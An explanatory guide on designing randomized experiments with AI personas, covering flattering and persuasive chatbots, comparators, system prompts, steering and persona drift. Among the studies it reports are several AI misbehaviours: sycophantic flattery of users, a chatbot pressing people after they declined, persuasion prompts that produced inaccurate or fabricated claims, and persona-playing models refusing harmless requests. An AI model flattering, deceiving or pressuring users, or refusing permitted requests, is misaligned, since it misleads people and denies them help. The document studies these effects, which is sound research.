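# Building controlled AI personas for randomized experiments on how AI influences people

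## What is a controlled AI persona, and what can an experiment with one show?

A controlled AI persona is a stable pattern of behaviour, such as warmth, flattery or persuasive intent, that researchers give to a chatbot for an experiment. They build two or more versions of the chatbot, assign people to them at random, and compare what those people believe, choose or feel afterwards. Psychologists, economists and AI safety researchers use the method to learn how an AI's character affects the people who talk to it. Observing ordinary users would be simpler but would tell researchers less, because people choose their own chatbots. If the keenest users of a flattering chatbot are unusually sure of themselves, the flattery may have caused it, or they may have been that confident before they started using it.

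### An invented study with two chatbots

Suppose a team wants to know whether flattery makes people more certain that they are in the right. The team recruits 1,000 adults who have recently quarrelled with a friend. Each rates the statement "I was in the right" from 0 (no agreement) to 100 (complete agreement), discusses the quarrel with a chatbot for ten minutes, and then rates the statement again. Half talk to a chatbot that often praises their judgement and character. The other half talk to a chatbot that has the same job but offers no such praise. The two chatbots are designed to differ only in how much they flatter.

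Under random assignment, chance alone decides which chatbot each person talks to, so the team doesn't need to know everything that makes people stubborn. With 500 people in each group, the groups will be closely alike in age, temper and the seriousness of their quarrels, and also in traits that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between them comes from either the chatbots or chance.

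Suppose both groups start at an average of 60, and the flattered group ends at 65 while the plain-chatbot group ends at 62. The plain chatbot is the comparator, the condition against which the team measures the persona's effect. That effect is (65 − 60) − (62 − 60) = 3 points. Without a comparator, the team would have reported 5 points, including the 2 that appear without flattery.

The 3 points are an estimate of the average treatment effect. Each participant has two possible ratings, one after a flattering conversation and one after a plain one, and the team sees only one of them, so it can't know the effect on any single person. It can estimate the average effect because each half was drawn at random and can stand in for the whole 1,000. An average of 3 points might mean that everybody's rating moved a little, or that one person in ten moved by 30 points and the rest not at all.

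The more widely people vary, the larger the gap that luck alone could produce. Suppose the change from first to second rating has a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of 16 points in each group. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then √(16²/500 + 16²/500), or about 1.01 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 3 ± 1.98, or roughly 1 to 5 points. If the team repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals it built this way would contain the true average effect. This interval excludes zero, so luck is a poor explanation of the gap, but the effect could still be as small as 1 point.

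Asking for a rating before the conversation makes the estimate more precise, because people differ more in their ratings than in how much their ratings change. If the final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing final ratings alone gives an effect of 3 ± 3.1 points, and that interval includes zero.

### Where the flattery comes from

The chatbot in such a study runs on a language model, a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it has a full reply. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, often billions of numbers set by training on large amounts of text, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its internal activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular text,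 so they change with every message. Researchers can build a persona by changing the input text, the weights or the activations.

The easiest way to create a persona is with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the participant does not see. The invented team could instruct both chatbots to help the user talk through a quarrel, and add a sentence to one chatbot's prompt asking for frequent praise. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used prompting to make an AI adviser more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users, validate them and flatter them.

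Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The team trains the model further on example conversations with flattering replies until it becomes likely to give such replies even without being instructed to.

Steering adds a list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's activations while it produces a reply, without changing its instructions or weights. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used steering to make Llama-3.1-70B more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They multiplied the vector by values from −1 to +1 to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and intimate. At zero, participants talked to the developer's default model. According to Kirk and colleagues, one advantage of steering is that it is harder for a participant's messages to override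 than a written instruction.

### What counts as influence

The invented study measures an attitude, as does much of the persuasion research. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their position on a political issue from 0 to 100, received a randomly assigned AI treatment, and immediately answered the same questions again. This design measures change within minutes, but not how long it lasts. Experiments can also use an AI that isn't told to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants spoke for about ten minutes with a model whose system prompt set the topic and the length of replies but contained no instruction to persuade. The study examined whether people's beliefs shift when a model keeps to the opinions it already expresses.

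Choices are a harder test than ratings because they may have consequences. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to divide money with a stranger or allocate a portfolio. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then had no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI adviser, or a chat with an adviser whose prompt made it more sycophantic. The ordinary adviser was already sycophantic by the study's measure, because it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the ordinary adviser to drive those choices apart.

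The extra sycophancy weakened the moderating effect, but whether sycophancy "polarizes" depends on what it is compared with. The more sycophantic adviser pushed people towards their initial leanings compared with the ordinary adviser, but the experiment detected no such effect compared with having no AI chat.

Intentions fall somewhere between attitudes and choices. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a past conflict than people who had talked to an anti-sycophantic one. The experiment measured what participants said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. In *Methodological Middle Spaces*, Aghajari, Baumer and colleagues (2023) give privacy as an example of a domain where beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actual behaviour differ significantly.

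Attachment and reliance take longer to form, so Kirk and colleagues followed 2,028 British adults through four weeks of short conversations. They measured attachment partly as separation distress, the sadness people felt when the conversations ended. Their measure of reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. The relationship-seeking versions raised separation distress by about 6 points and reliance by about 3 points relative to the relationship-avoiding ones. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, as the novelty wore off. A one-session study that measured only enjoyment would have recorded the appeal at its peak and missed the attachment.

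### From hidden people to language models

Experimenters were scripting conversation partners long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, one real participant judged the lengths of lines alongside actors who posed as participants and deliberately gave the same wrong answer. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter in an open textbook, uses these actors to define the term "confederate". Asch's confederates only had to call out a line length, but a confederate in a free conversation has to improvise and may change the dialogue that the experimenter wants to study. Kuhlen and Brennan (2012) weigh this danger against the benefits of using confederates in *Language in dialogue*.

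Computer scientists reversed the disguise by having a person pose as a machine. The classic account is Kelley's 1984 paper, *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*. Participants believed they were typing to a calendar program that understood English. The program was only partly finished, so Kelley secretly intercepted the messages from another room and supplied the answers it could not. He called this the OZ paradigm, and such experiments became known as Wizard of Oz studies, after the man behind the curtain. Fifteen people took part while he was still stepping in, and six more tested the finished program.

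Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg observed in *Wizard of Oz Studies* that people type slowly and make spelling mistakes, while computer output is fast and consistent, which makes it hard for a person to play a computer. For one simulated travel agency, they gave the hidden operator menus holding about 40 pages of ready-made text. They collected some 150 dialogues across nine systems. Aghajari and colleagues credit the technique with both realism and experimental control, but say that relying on a human operator severely limits the number of participants.

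In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) gave the human operator's role to the language model GPT-4. Under the name Jamie, it chatted with 56 people and tried to interest them in electric cars. Participants mostly liked the conversations, although many recognized Jamie as a bot because it typed too fast. In the transcripts, Jamie also kept pressing people after they had made their reluctance clear, and assumed that they could charge a car at home.

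Researchers have since built tools that make it routine to use this kind of partner. *Integrating Generative AI into Experiments*, by Costello, Rand and colleagues, calls the AI a "confederate+", and *Generative AI as a Research Confederate*, by Garvey and Blanchard (2025), offers a toolkit for configuring one. In *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025) describe software that adds a chat window to an ordinary online survey and stores every conversation. They note that researchers can now configure an AI to play roles that once required trained actors.

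Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was much larger than Dahlbäck and colleagues', with 10,000 human–AI interactions compared with 150 dialogues. The AI responds live to what each participant says, and researchers can later use the complete transcripts to measure what it wrote.

Researchers who use an AI persona give up control over the exact words. Asch could decide in advance what each actor would answer, but a chatbot composes new text in response to whatever each participant types, so no two people in the flattering condition receive the same flattery. Costello and colleagues describe the treatment as standardized at the level of the prompt, and warn that a change in the prompt does not produce an identical change in behaviour. According to emlyon business school's *When AI becomes a research partner*, generative AI has less to offer studies that require absolute control, and established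 methods still have a role there.

### What random assignment leaves open

Because nobody writes the chatbot's replies in advance, the invented team has to check whether its chatbot actually flattered participants. A manipulation check measures whether the conditions differed in the intended trait. The team could ask participants how much praise they received, or have raters score the transcripts for praise, which would also show whether the chatbot followed its instructions in each condition. Psychologists have often skipped such checks. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* reports that Chester and Lasko examined 348 manipulations published in a leading social psychology journal and found that only a third came with a manipulation check, while 48% were supported only by their apparent plausibility. However, asking participants about praise before the final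 rating may prompt them to discount it, and *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* recommends pilot studies as an often better place for such checks. Scoring stored transcripts avoids this problem because participants don't see the scoring.

Now suppose the check confirms that the praise is there, but the transcripts also show that the flattering chatbot wrote longer replies and mentioned the friend's side of the quarrel half as often. Either difference could make people surer that they were in the right, even without the compliments. These are confounding features, meaning properties of the AI's text, other than the intended trait, that differ between the conditions and affect the outcome. Recruiting another 10,000 people would not remove them, because random assignment balances the people in the two groups but not the chatbots they talk to.

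This difficulty predates chatbots, and *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) illustrates it with descriptions of political candidates that do or do not mention military service. Researchers can randomize which description a voter reads, but they want to know the effect of military service, and they cannot add that to a text without choosing particular words for it. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) distinguishes two effects. The first is the effect of reading texts that have a feature, along with whatever else tends to accompany it, which researchers can estimate with a simple randomized experiment. The second is the effect of the feature itself with the rest of the text held constant, which requires either specially constructed texts or a statistical adjustment for everything else that varies.

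In the invented study, the team can therefore write that its flattering chatbot made people about 3 points surer of themselves than its plain chatbot did, which is a finding about the two systems it built. To write that flattery made people surer of themselves, the team would need further evidence that the praise caused the difference, rather than the longer replies or the absence of the friend's side of the story.

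## What should the manipulated AI be compared with?

In the invented study, ratings rose by 5 points with the flattering chatbot and 2 with the plain one, so the effect of flattery was 3 points. If a third group had sat quietly for ten minutes and its average rating had dropped from 60 to 58, the flattering chatbot's effect compared with that group would be 7 points, and even the plain chatbot would have an effect of 4.

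Researchers mostly choose among five comparators.

| Comparator | Question it answers | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | What changes when people consult this AI instead of deciding alone? | The AI's words from the extra time and thought |
| A conversation on an unrelated topic | Does it matter that the AI discussed this subject? | The persona from the information and arguments |
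| The default model | What changes if the usual model gets more of the trait? | The trait's total effect from the part already present in the default |
| The opposite persona | Does it matter which end of the range people meet? | A push from one end from a pull by the other |
| A human | Does the AI do more than a person in the same role? | Character from speed, length and knowledge |

### Three headlines from one experiment

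Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on AI advice shows how much the choice of comparison matters, because it included both a no-chat condition and an ordinary adviser. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten of the 30 decisions: three without a chat, three after talking to the ordinary adviser, three after talking to a more sycophantic one, and one in a condition picked at random. In one task, they had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent would double, but there was a 10% risk that it would be lost. Participants first indicated whether they leaned towards sending a little or a lot. In the chat conditions, they then talked to the adviser for two and a half to four minutes before deciding.

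Both advisers had the same system prompt, except for one added sentence that instructed the more sycophantic adviser to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. That sentence raised the share of the adviser's arguments supporting the user's leaning from 62% to 77%.

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned up and people who leaned down. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary adviser lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.11 and raised those of people leaning down by 0.10, which narrowed the gap to 0.81 (figures are rounded). With the more sycophantic adviser, the gap was about 1.00.

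These numbers support three accurate headlines, each based on a different comparison. "AI advice brings people's choices together" compares the ordinary adviser with no chat. "Sycophantic AI has no clear effect on polarization" compares the more sycophantic adviser with no chat, where the difference of 0.03 was too small to distinguish from zero. "Sycophancy pushes choices apart" compares the two advisers, whose gaps differed by about 0.18. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the added instruction, but many readers would take its headline to mean that people end up further apart than if they had never consulted an AI, which the experiment did not find.

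The no-chat condition has its own weakness, because people who chatted also spent about three minutes longer on the decision. The extra time alone is a poor explanation here, since people spent a similar amount of time with the more sycophantic adviser and the gap barely changed. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary adviser, which suggests they learned something from it.

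### Talking about something else

A conversation on an unrelated topic gives the comparison group the same experience of chatting with an AI. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group talked about travel destinations while others discussed a policy topic. *Just the Facts* (2026), on conspiracy beliefs, used three control topics: the American medical system, firefighters, and cats versus dogs. Using several topics helps protect the comparison if one happens to relate to the outcome, as the medical system might.

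Comparing the manipulated AI with an off-topic chat doesn't show whether people needed a conversation or would have responded the same way to a page of text. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) gave its control group an AI-written response to the same dilemma in the same chat window, but removed the box for typing a reply. The difference between the groups then reflects the effect of the exchange, including any new material it brought up.

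Control conversations can also drift towards the treatment. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, raise this problem with a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which people had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with a chatbot. The trial used the open-ended group as its reference, although those participants could discuss personal matters too. Ophir and colleagues would have preferred the non-personal group. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports the extent of such drift in a study with the same three kinds of conversation. People spent 43.1% of their conversations on emotional support when assigned personal topics, 9.6% when assigned open-ended topics, and close to zero when assigned non-personal topics.

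### The default model has a character too

Developers have already trained the default model to behave in particular ways, so it may not be a neutral baseline for a study of sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini without persona instructions (the default) with three versions whose system prompts gave it an objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic persona. Each question had two possible answers and the user first stated a view, so a model that ignored that view would agree with it about half the time. The default model agreed 71.7% to 79.9% of the time, depending on the set of questions. On the set where it agreed 71.7% of the time, it was about halfway between the objective persona, which agreed 54.8% of the time, and the strongly sycophantic one, which agreed 89.5% of the time.

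Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective persona 0.81 points less respectful than the strongly sycophantic one. Almost all of that gap came from the objective persona, which scored 0.78 points below the default model. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly above the default on respect, satisfaction or trust, though with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small gain. Without the default for comparison, a reader might conclude that sycophancy made the model seem more respectful.

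Naveed and Fain call their main result an accuracy-approval gap. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic persona, yet people liked the objective persona least. The accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The choice of persona had no detectable effect on how often people revised their opinions, or on the quality of the emails that another 198 people wrote with its feedback.

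### When the task has a right answer

It is hard to say what would count as a neutral conversation about a four-day week. Batista and Griffiths (2026) avoided this difficulty in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* by using a number puzzle. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, an AI gave them another sequence.

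If someone guessed "increases by 2", the confirming AI might offer 8-10-12, which fits the guess. The disconfirming AI might offer 2-8-14, which doesn't fit the guess but follows the true rule. Another version drew on a list of random even numbers regardless of the guess. The default GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which sequences to offer, and an "agreeable" version was told to praise the person's thinking.

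The random sequences are a neutral comparison because they come from the true rule. Batista and Griffiths use a model of an ideal reasoner to show why this matters. After seeing some data d₀, the reasoner gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h|d₀) and picks one, h\*, as a guess. New evidence d₁ changes these probabilities in proportion to p(d₁|h), the chance of that evidence if h were true. If the AI draws its examples from the true rule, the reasoner gradually approaches the truth. If it draws them from h\* and the reasoner doesn't realize this, each example makes h\* seem more likely, whether or not it is right. Averaged over many such reasoners, the probability of each hypothesis stays at p(h|d₀), so the group learns nothing even though its members grow more confident in their guesses.

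Among the 504 people who gave a final guess, the share who found the rule was 29.5% with random sequences, 14.1% with the disconfirming AI, 11.8% with the agreeable AI, 8.4% with the confirming AI and 5.9% with default GPT. Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming AI and 5.4 with default GPT, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming AI and 56.8 with random sequences.

If Batista and Griffiths had compared the confirming AI only with default GPT, they would have found no significant difference in how often people found the rule, and might have concluded that confirmation does no harm. Comparing the default with random sequences showed how badly people did with it. The disconfirming AI would have been a poor substitute for the random sequences. People found the rule only about half as often with it as with random sequences, and its 5.7-point lead over the confirming AI was not statistically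 significant.

Batista and Griffiths describe discovery rates under default GPT and the confirming AI as statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points in either direction, twice the default's own discovery rate. The comparison of confidence is also less secure than random assignment would suggest, because 16.1% of people in the random-sequence group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group.

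### What a human comparator adds and confuses

A chatbot that changes people's minds may be no more persuasive than a well-prepared person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so the researchers could measure the human and AI persuaders against the same baseline.

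The AI's lead depended on which humans it was compared with. It moved attitudes 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6%. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

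But humans and AI systems differ in more than persuasive skill. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore coached 43 of the debaters against the AI and also built a slower version that wrote messages of human length. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the slower version's lead over them was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The slower version also made fewer fact-checkable claims per conversation, about 12 compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI.

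The unrestricted comparison is appropriate for claims about what AI systems can do in text chats, because speed is part of what they offer. A claim that AI argues better than experts, message for message, would need the slowed version, in which the AI's lead disappears. Even that match is imperfect, because participants found the slowed AI more humanlike and less enjoyable, so the restriction changed more than the amount of information. The chat software also kept human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

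Another difference is what people believe about their partner. Hackenburg and colleagues handled this by hiding the partner's identity. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people read relationship advice written by a human or a language model and labeled as human or AI regardless of who wrote it. This design separates the effect of the writing, measured by comparing human and AI texts under the same label, from the effect of the belief, measured by comparing labels on texts from the same source.

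### Engaging chatbots and dull controls

Health researchers worry that weak comparators make chatbots look like better treatments than they are. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, warn that trials often compare a highly engaging chatbot with a control as minimal as basic educational material. Patients may feel better because they received attention or expected to improve, regardless of the therapy the chatbot delivers. A good control may therefore need to match the chatbot's look, interactivity and demands on time, while leaving out the component being tested. If the control includes some of that component, the trial can miss a real benefit.

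*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no intervention. After three weeks, scores on the main depression questionnaire had improved by 0.47 standard deviations with the therapy chatbot and 0.44 with ChatGPT, relative to no intervention. The therapy chatbot did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any outcome. Without the ChatGPT group, the researchers might have credited the therapeutic method with a benefit that people also got from a general chatbot. But this was a pilot with 147 people, and only 39% of the therapy group completed every session, so a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

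The same pattern appears in pooled trials with university students. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations compared with waiting lists and other low-intensity controls. It could pool only two trials that compared one chatbot with another, and the combined estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm.

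### Choosing a comparator from the claim

Goldberg, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials*, list 11 kinds of control and the conclusion each supports. They rank "no treatment" as the weakest comparison but still consider it suitable for early research. Adding one ingredient to an otherwise identical treatment gives very strong evidence about that ingredient but none about the treatment as a whole. Conlon and Schwardmann's two advisers differ by one such ingredient, so their experiment also needed the no-chat condition.

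A team running a persona experiment should choose the comparator by completing the claim it wants to make, such as "People who talk to this AI become surer of themselves than they would if...". If the claim ends with "the same AI didn't flatter them", the team needs a version of the AI that differs only in praise. If it ends with "they had thought it over alone", the team needs a group that has the same amount of time but no conversation. If it ends with "they had used the chatbot they have now", the team needs the default model and should measure how much that model already flatters.

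Many teams will want to make more than one of these claims, but each additional comparator makes the estimates less precise. The invented study had 1,000 people in two groups and estimated its 3-point effect to within about 2 points. If the same 1,000 people were split into four groups, the margin for each comparison would be 2.8 points. Conlon and Schwardmann needed fewer participants because they put everyone through every condition, and the ordinary adviser's effect did not differ significantly between early and late tasks. This design works for short, separate decisions, but not for an outcome such as attachment, where weeks with one persona could change how a person responds to the next.

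## How is a persona built with a system prompt?

After choosing a plain chatbot as its comparator, the invented team has to write instructions for both chatbots. It can rewrite them in minutes without access to the model's weights, but it is hard to change the flattery without changing anything else.

### Writing and testing a pair of prompts

The team first defines the trait narrowly enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether it is present. "Flattering" could cover praise, agreement or general friendliness, so a better definition is "praises the user's judgement or character", which readers can count.

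Both prompts next tell the chatbot to help the user talk through a quarrel, to ask one question at a time, to keep replies under 80 words, and to mention the friend's point of view. The flattering chatbot's prompt adds one sentence telling it to praise the user's judgement or character in most replies. The plain chatbot's prompt may also need a sentence telling it to avoid such praise, because the default model may already offer some.

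*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Jung et al., 2026) includes a pair of system prompts. Both tell the model to converse with the user and keep its replies to a sentence or two. One adds a sentence asking it to occasionally share "intimate information about yourself", such as a preference or a small experience. A language model then scored every message from 0 to 3. With the extra sentence, the chatbot's average self-disclosure score rose from 0.00 to 0.80, as intended. Its empathy score also rose, from 0.93 to 1.49, although neither prompt mentions empathy.

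Side effects like this are a good reason to test prompts before anybody takes part. The team could write 20 standard user messages, including some awkward ones, such as from a user who is plainly at fault or who asks for no more compliments. It should send each message several times, because a model's replies are partly random. A setting called temperature controls how varied they are (Blanchard, Duani and colleagues, 2025, *New Tools, New Rules*). Sending each message ten times to both chatbots produces 400 replies to compare. If the flattering replies are longer or leave out the friend, the team revises the prompts and tests them again.

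After several rounds of this, the prompts may work well only on those 20 messages. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends refining a prompt on one set of cases and testing it on another. That advice is about prompts for classifying text, but it applies equally to personas. Some of the test cases should be whole conversations, since a model that keeps to its persona for one message may not do so for ten minutes.

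When the prompts pass, the team freezes them. Lin advises archiving the exact text with the model's version, the date and settings such as temperature, because a provider may update a model without announcing it.

### Eight ways to ask for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, compared prompts on a far larger scale, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured their effect against a control group that had none.

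For each conversation, they picked one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each named an approach:

- presenting facts and evidence
- telling stories
- showing that other people agree
- appealing to the listener's own moral values, known as moral reframing
- drawing out the listener's views before arguing, known as deep canvassing
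- combining devices found in parliamentary debates

The last prompt described all of these and let the model choose.

The information prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, moved attitudes by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt, which only told the model to be persuasive. The next best prompt moved them 1.37 points more than the basic prompt did. The moral reframing and deep canvassing prompts, both drawn from research on political persuasion, did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

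Random assignment makes the comparison between the eight prompts fair, but it is weaker evidence about the eight techniques, because each was tested with only one prompt. Moral reframing may not suit chatbots, or the models may have followed that particular prompt poorly.

Although the information prompt asked for high-quality evidence, it also made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o less accurate. Only 62% of the model's checkable claims were accurate under this prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The model also made many more claims. A study that used this prompt to represent "persuasive AI" would partly be studying less accurate AI.

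The researchers also told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt. If they had labelled this condition "deceptive AI" without checking the claims, they would have been comparing two very similar chatbots.

The experiments also show why a team should record the model's version. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger difference than the one between the information and basic prompts.

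### One pair of prompts is one sample of the trait

If a second team wrote its own pair of prompts from the same definition of flattery, its chatbot might praise people more warmly or at different moments, and the measured effect would probably differ even with unlimited participants. Small changes in wording can greatly affect a language model's output. Lin cites research in which models' moral judgements shifted when the label "Case 1" was changed to "(A)".

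A claim about flattery in general therefore rests on two samples, one of people and one of prompts. Suppose each condition has n participants, divided equally among k prompts. Let s be the standard deviation of the outcome among participants who receive the same prompt, and t the standard deviation of the average outcome across all the prompts the team might have written for that condition. Averaging over k prompts leaves a variance of t²/k from the choice of prompts, and averaging over n people leaves s²/n from the choice of people. The effect is a difference between two conditions, so both variances count twice:

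standard error = √(2(t²/k + s²/n))

If t is 2 points, s is 20 points and n is 1,000 people per condition (all invented values), the standard error with one prompt per condition is √(2(4 + 0.4)), or about 2.97 points. With eight prompts per condition, it is √(2(0.5 + 0.4)), or about 1.34 points. The usual formula leaves out the choice of prompts and gives √(2 × 0.4), or about 0.89 points.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% margin |
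|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the choice of prompts | 0.89 | ± 1.8 |
| One prompt per condition | 2.97 | ± 5.8 |
| Eight prompts per condition | 1.34 | ± 2.6 |

A 3-point effect would appear statistically significant by the usual formula. Its confidence interval would still exclude zero with eight prompts, but not with one. Increasing the single-prompt study from 1,000 to 10,000 people per condition would reduce its standard error only from 2.97 to 2.84.

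The usual formula is enough for a claim about the team's own two chatbots, but a claim about flattery needs several prompts per condition. With only one, the team cannot estimate t from its data. A value of 2 points is conceivable, because the information and basic prompts both told models to persuade people and their effects still differed by 2.3 points.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent draws from all those the team might have written. Eight light rewordings by one author count as closer to one independent prompt than to eight, so several people should each write a pair from the definition. If the two prompts in a pair share most of their text, quirks of that text affect both chatbots and partly cancel out, so the formula will tend to overstate the error.

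### Refusal and drift

A well-tested prompt can still fail during a conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven language models the roles of eight fictional characters. At the start of a conversation, the models refused more harmless requests when playing a character than when not. One model playing the teenager Juno MacGuff refused to give out Minnie Mouse's home address, while the model without a persona explained that Minnie lives in the world of Disney cartoons. If one chatbot in an experiment refuses more often than the other, researchers can't simply drop the conversations with refusals, because the people left in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

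Luz de Araujo and colleagues also ran conversations of more than 100 rounds, each consisting of a user's message and a reply. As the conversations went on, the models drifted back towards their default behaviour. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a model in character from the same model by default had fallen by 41%. Larger models stayed in character better, but none did so completely.

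The characters faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when users interviewed the characters about themselves. An ordinary request can displace a persona even when the participant isn't trying to, because it gives the model another instruction to satisfy.

Few real conversations last 100 rounds, but drift can begin much sooner. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half from the student and half from another language model playing a friend. After every four messages, four language models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last. The fitted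 rate of decline after the eighth message accounts for about 12 of those 20 points, so the score had already fallen by roughly 8 points between the fourth and eighth messages.

Leins and colleagues tried several ways of slowing the decline, with these results from the eighth message onwards:

| What the model received during the conversation | Reduction in the rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
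| Nothing | – | 7.6 |
| A two-sentence reminder of its persona | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The full persona prompt again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| New instructions naming the behaviours that had slipped | 87% | 18.9 |

In the last method, another language model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a short correction. The persona still faded. A simulated student may also have less reason to mention symptoms as a chat goes on, but the reminders slowed the decline, so at least part of it came from the model following its instructions less closely. A flattering chatbot talking to a person may drift at a different rate.

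If the control condition is the default model, a persona that drifts back toward that default makes the two conditions more alike and shrinks the measured effect. In a study of flattery, a weak result might then mean that flattery has little effect, or that the chatbot stopped flattering people after a few minutes.

The comparator can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used models' internal activations to track how closely they kept to their usual assistant character in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to that character in coding and writing tasks but moved well away from it in philosophical discussions about AI and in therapy-like conversations. A conversation about a painful quarrel looks more like therapy than coding, so the invented team should also check how its plain chatbot behaves in the final minutes.

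Reminders should go to both chatbots on the same schedule, with each chatbot receiving its own prompt again. Otherwise the conditions will differ in how often the model receives instructions as well as in flattery. Corrections written during the conversation keep the model in its persona more reliably, but they make the treatment harder to describe and repeat because another model writes part of each participant's prompt.

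### When participants choose their persona

Oh and colleagues used the two prompts they printed for the comparison conditions in a larger experiment. They recruited 210 people to talk about worries over work and assigned 70 to each of three conditions. Everyone first described their concern to a chatbot. One group then continued with a chatbot that had no persona, and another with a chatbot that made general remarks about itself. For the third group, the system wrote profiles of five fictional people who had faced a similar worry, and each participant read the profiles and chose one person to talk to.

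On a seven-point scale, people rated the chosen persona 5.75 for personal relevance, the chatbot that made general remarks about itself 4.24, and the one with no persona 4.19. They rated their bond with the chatbot 4.26, 3.25 and 2.89, respectively. All three groups felt about equally comfortable.

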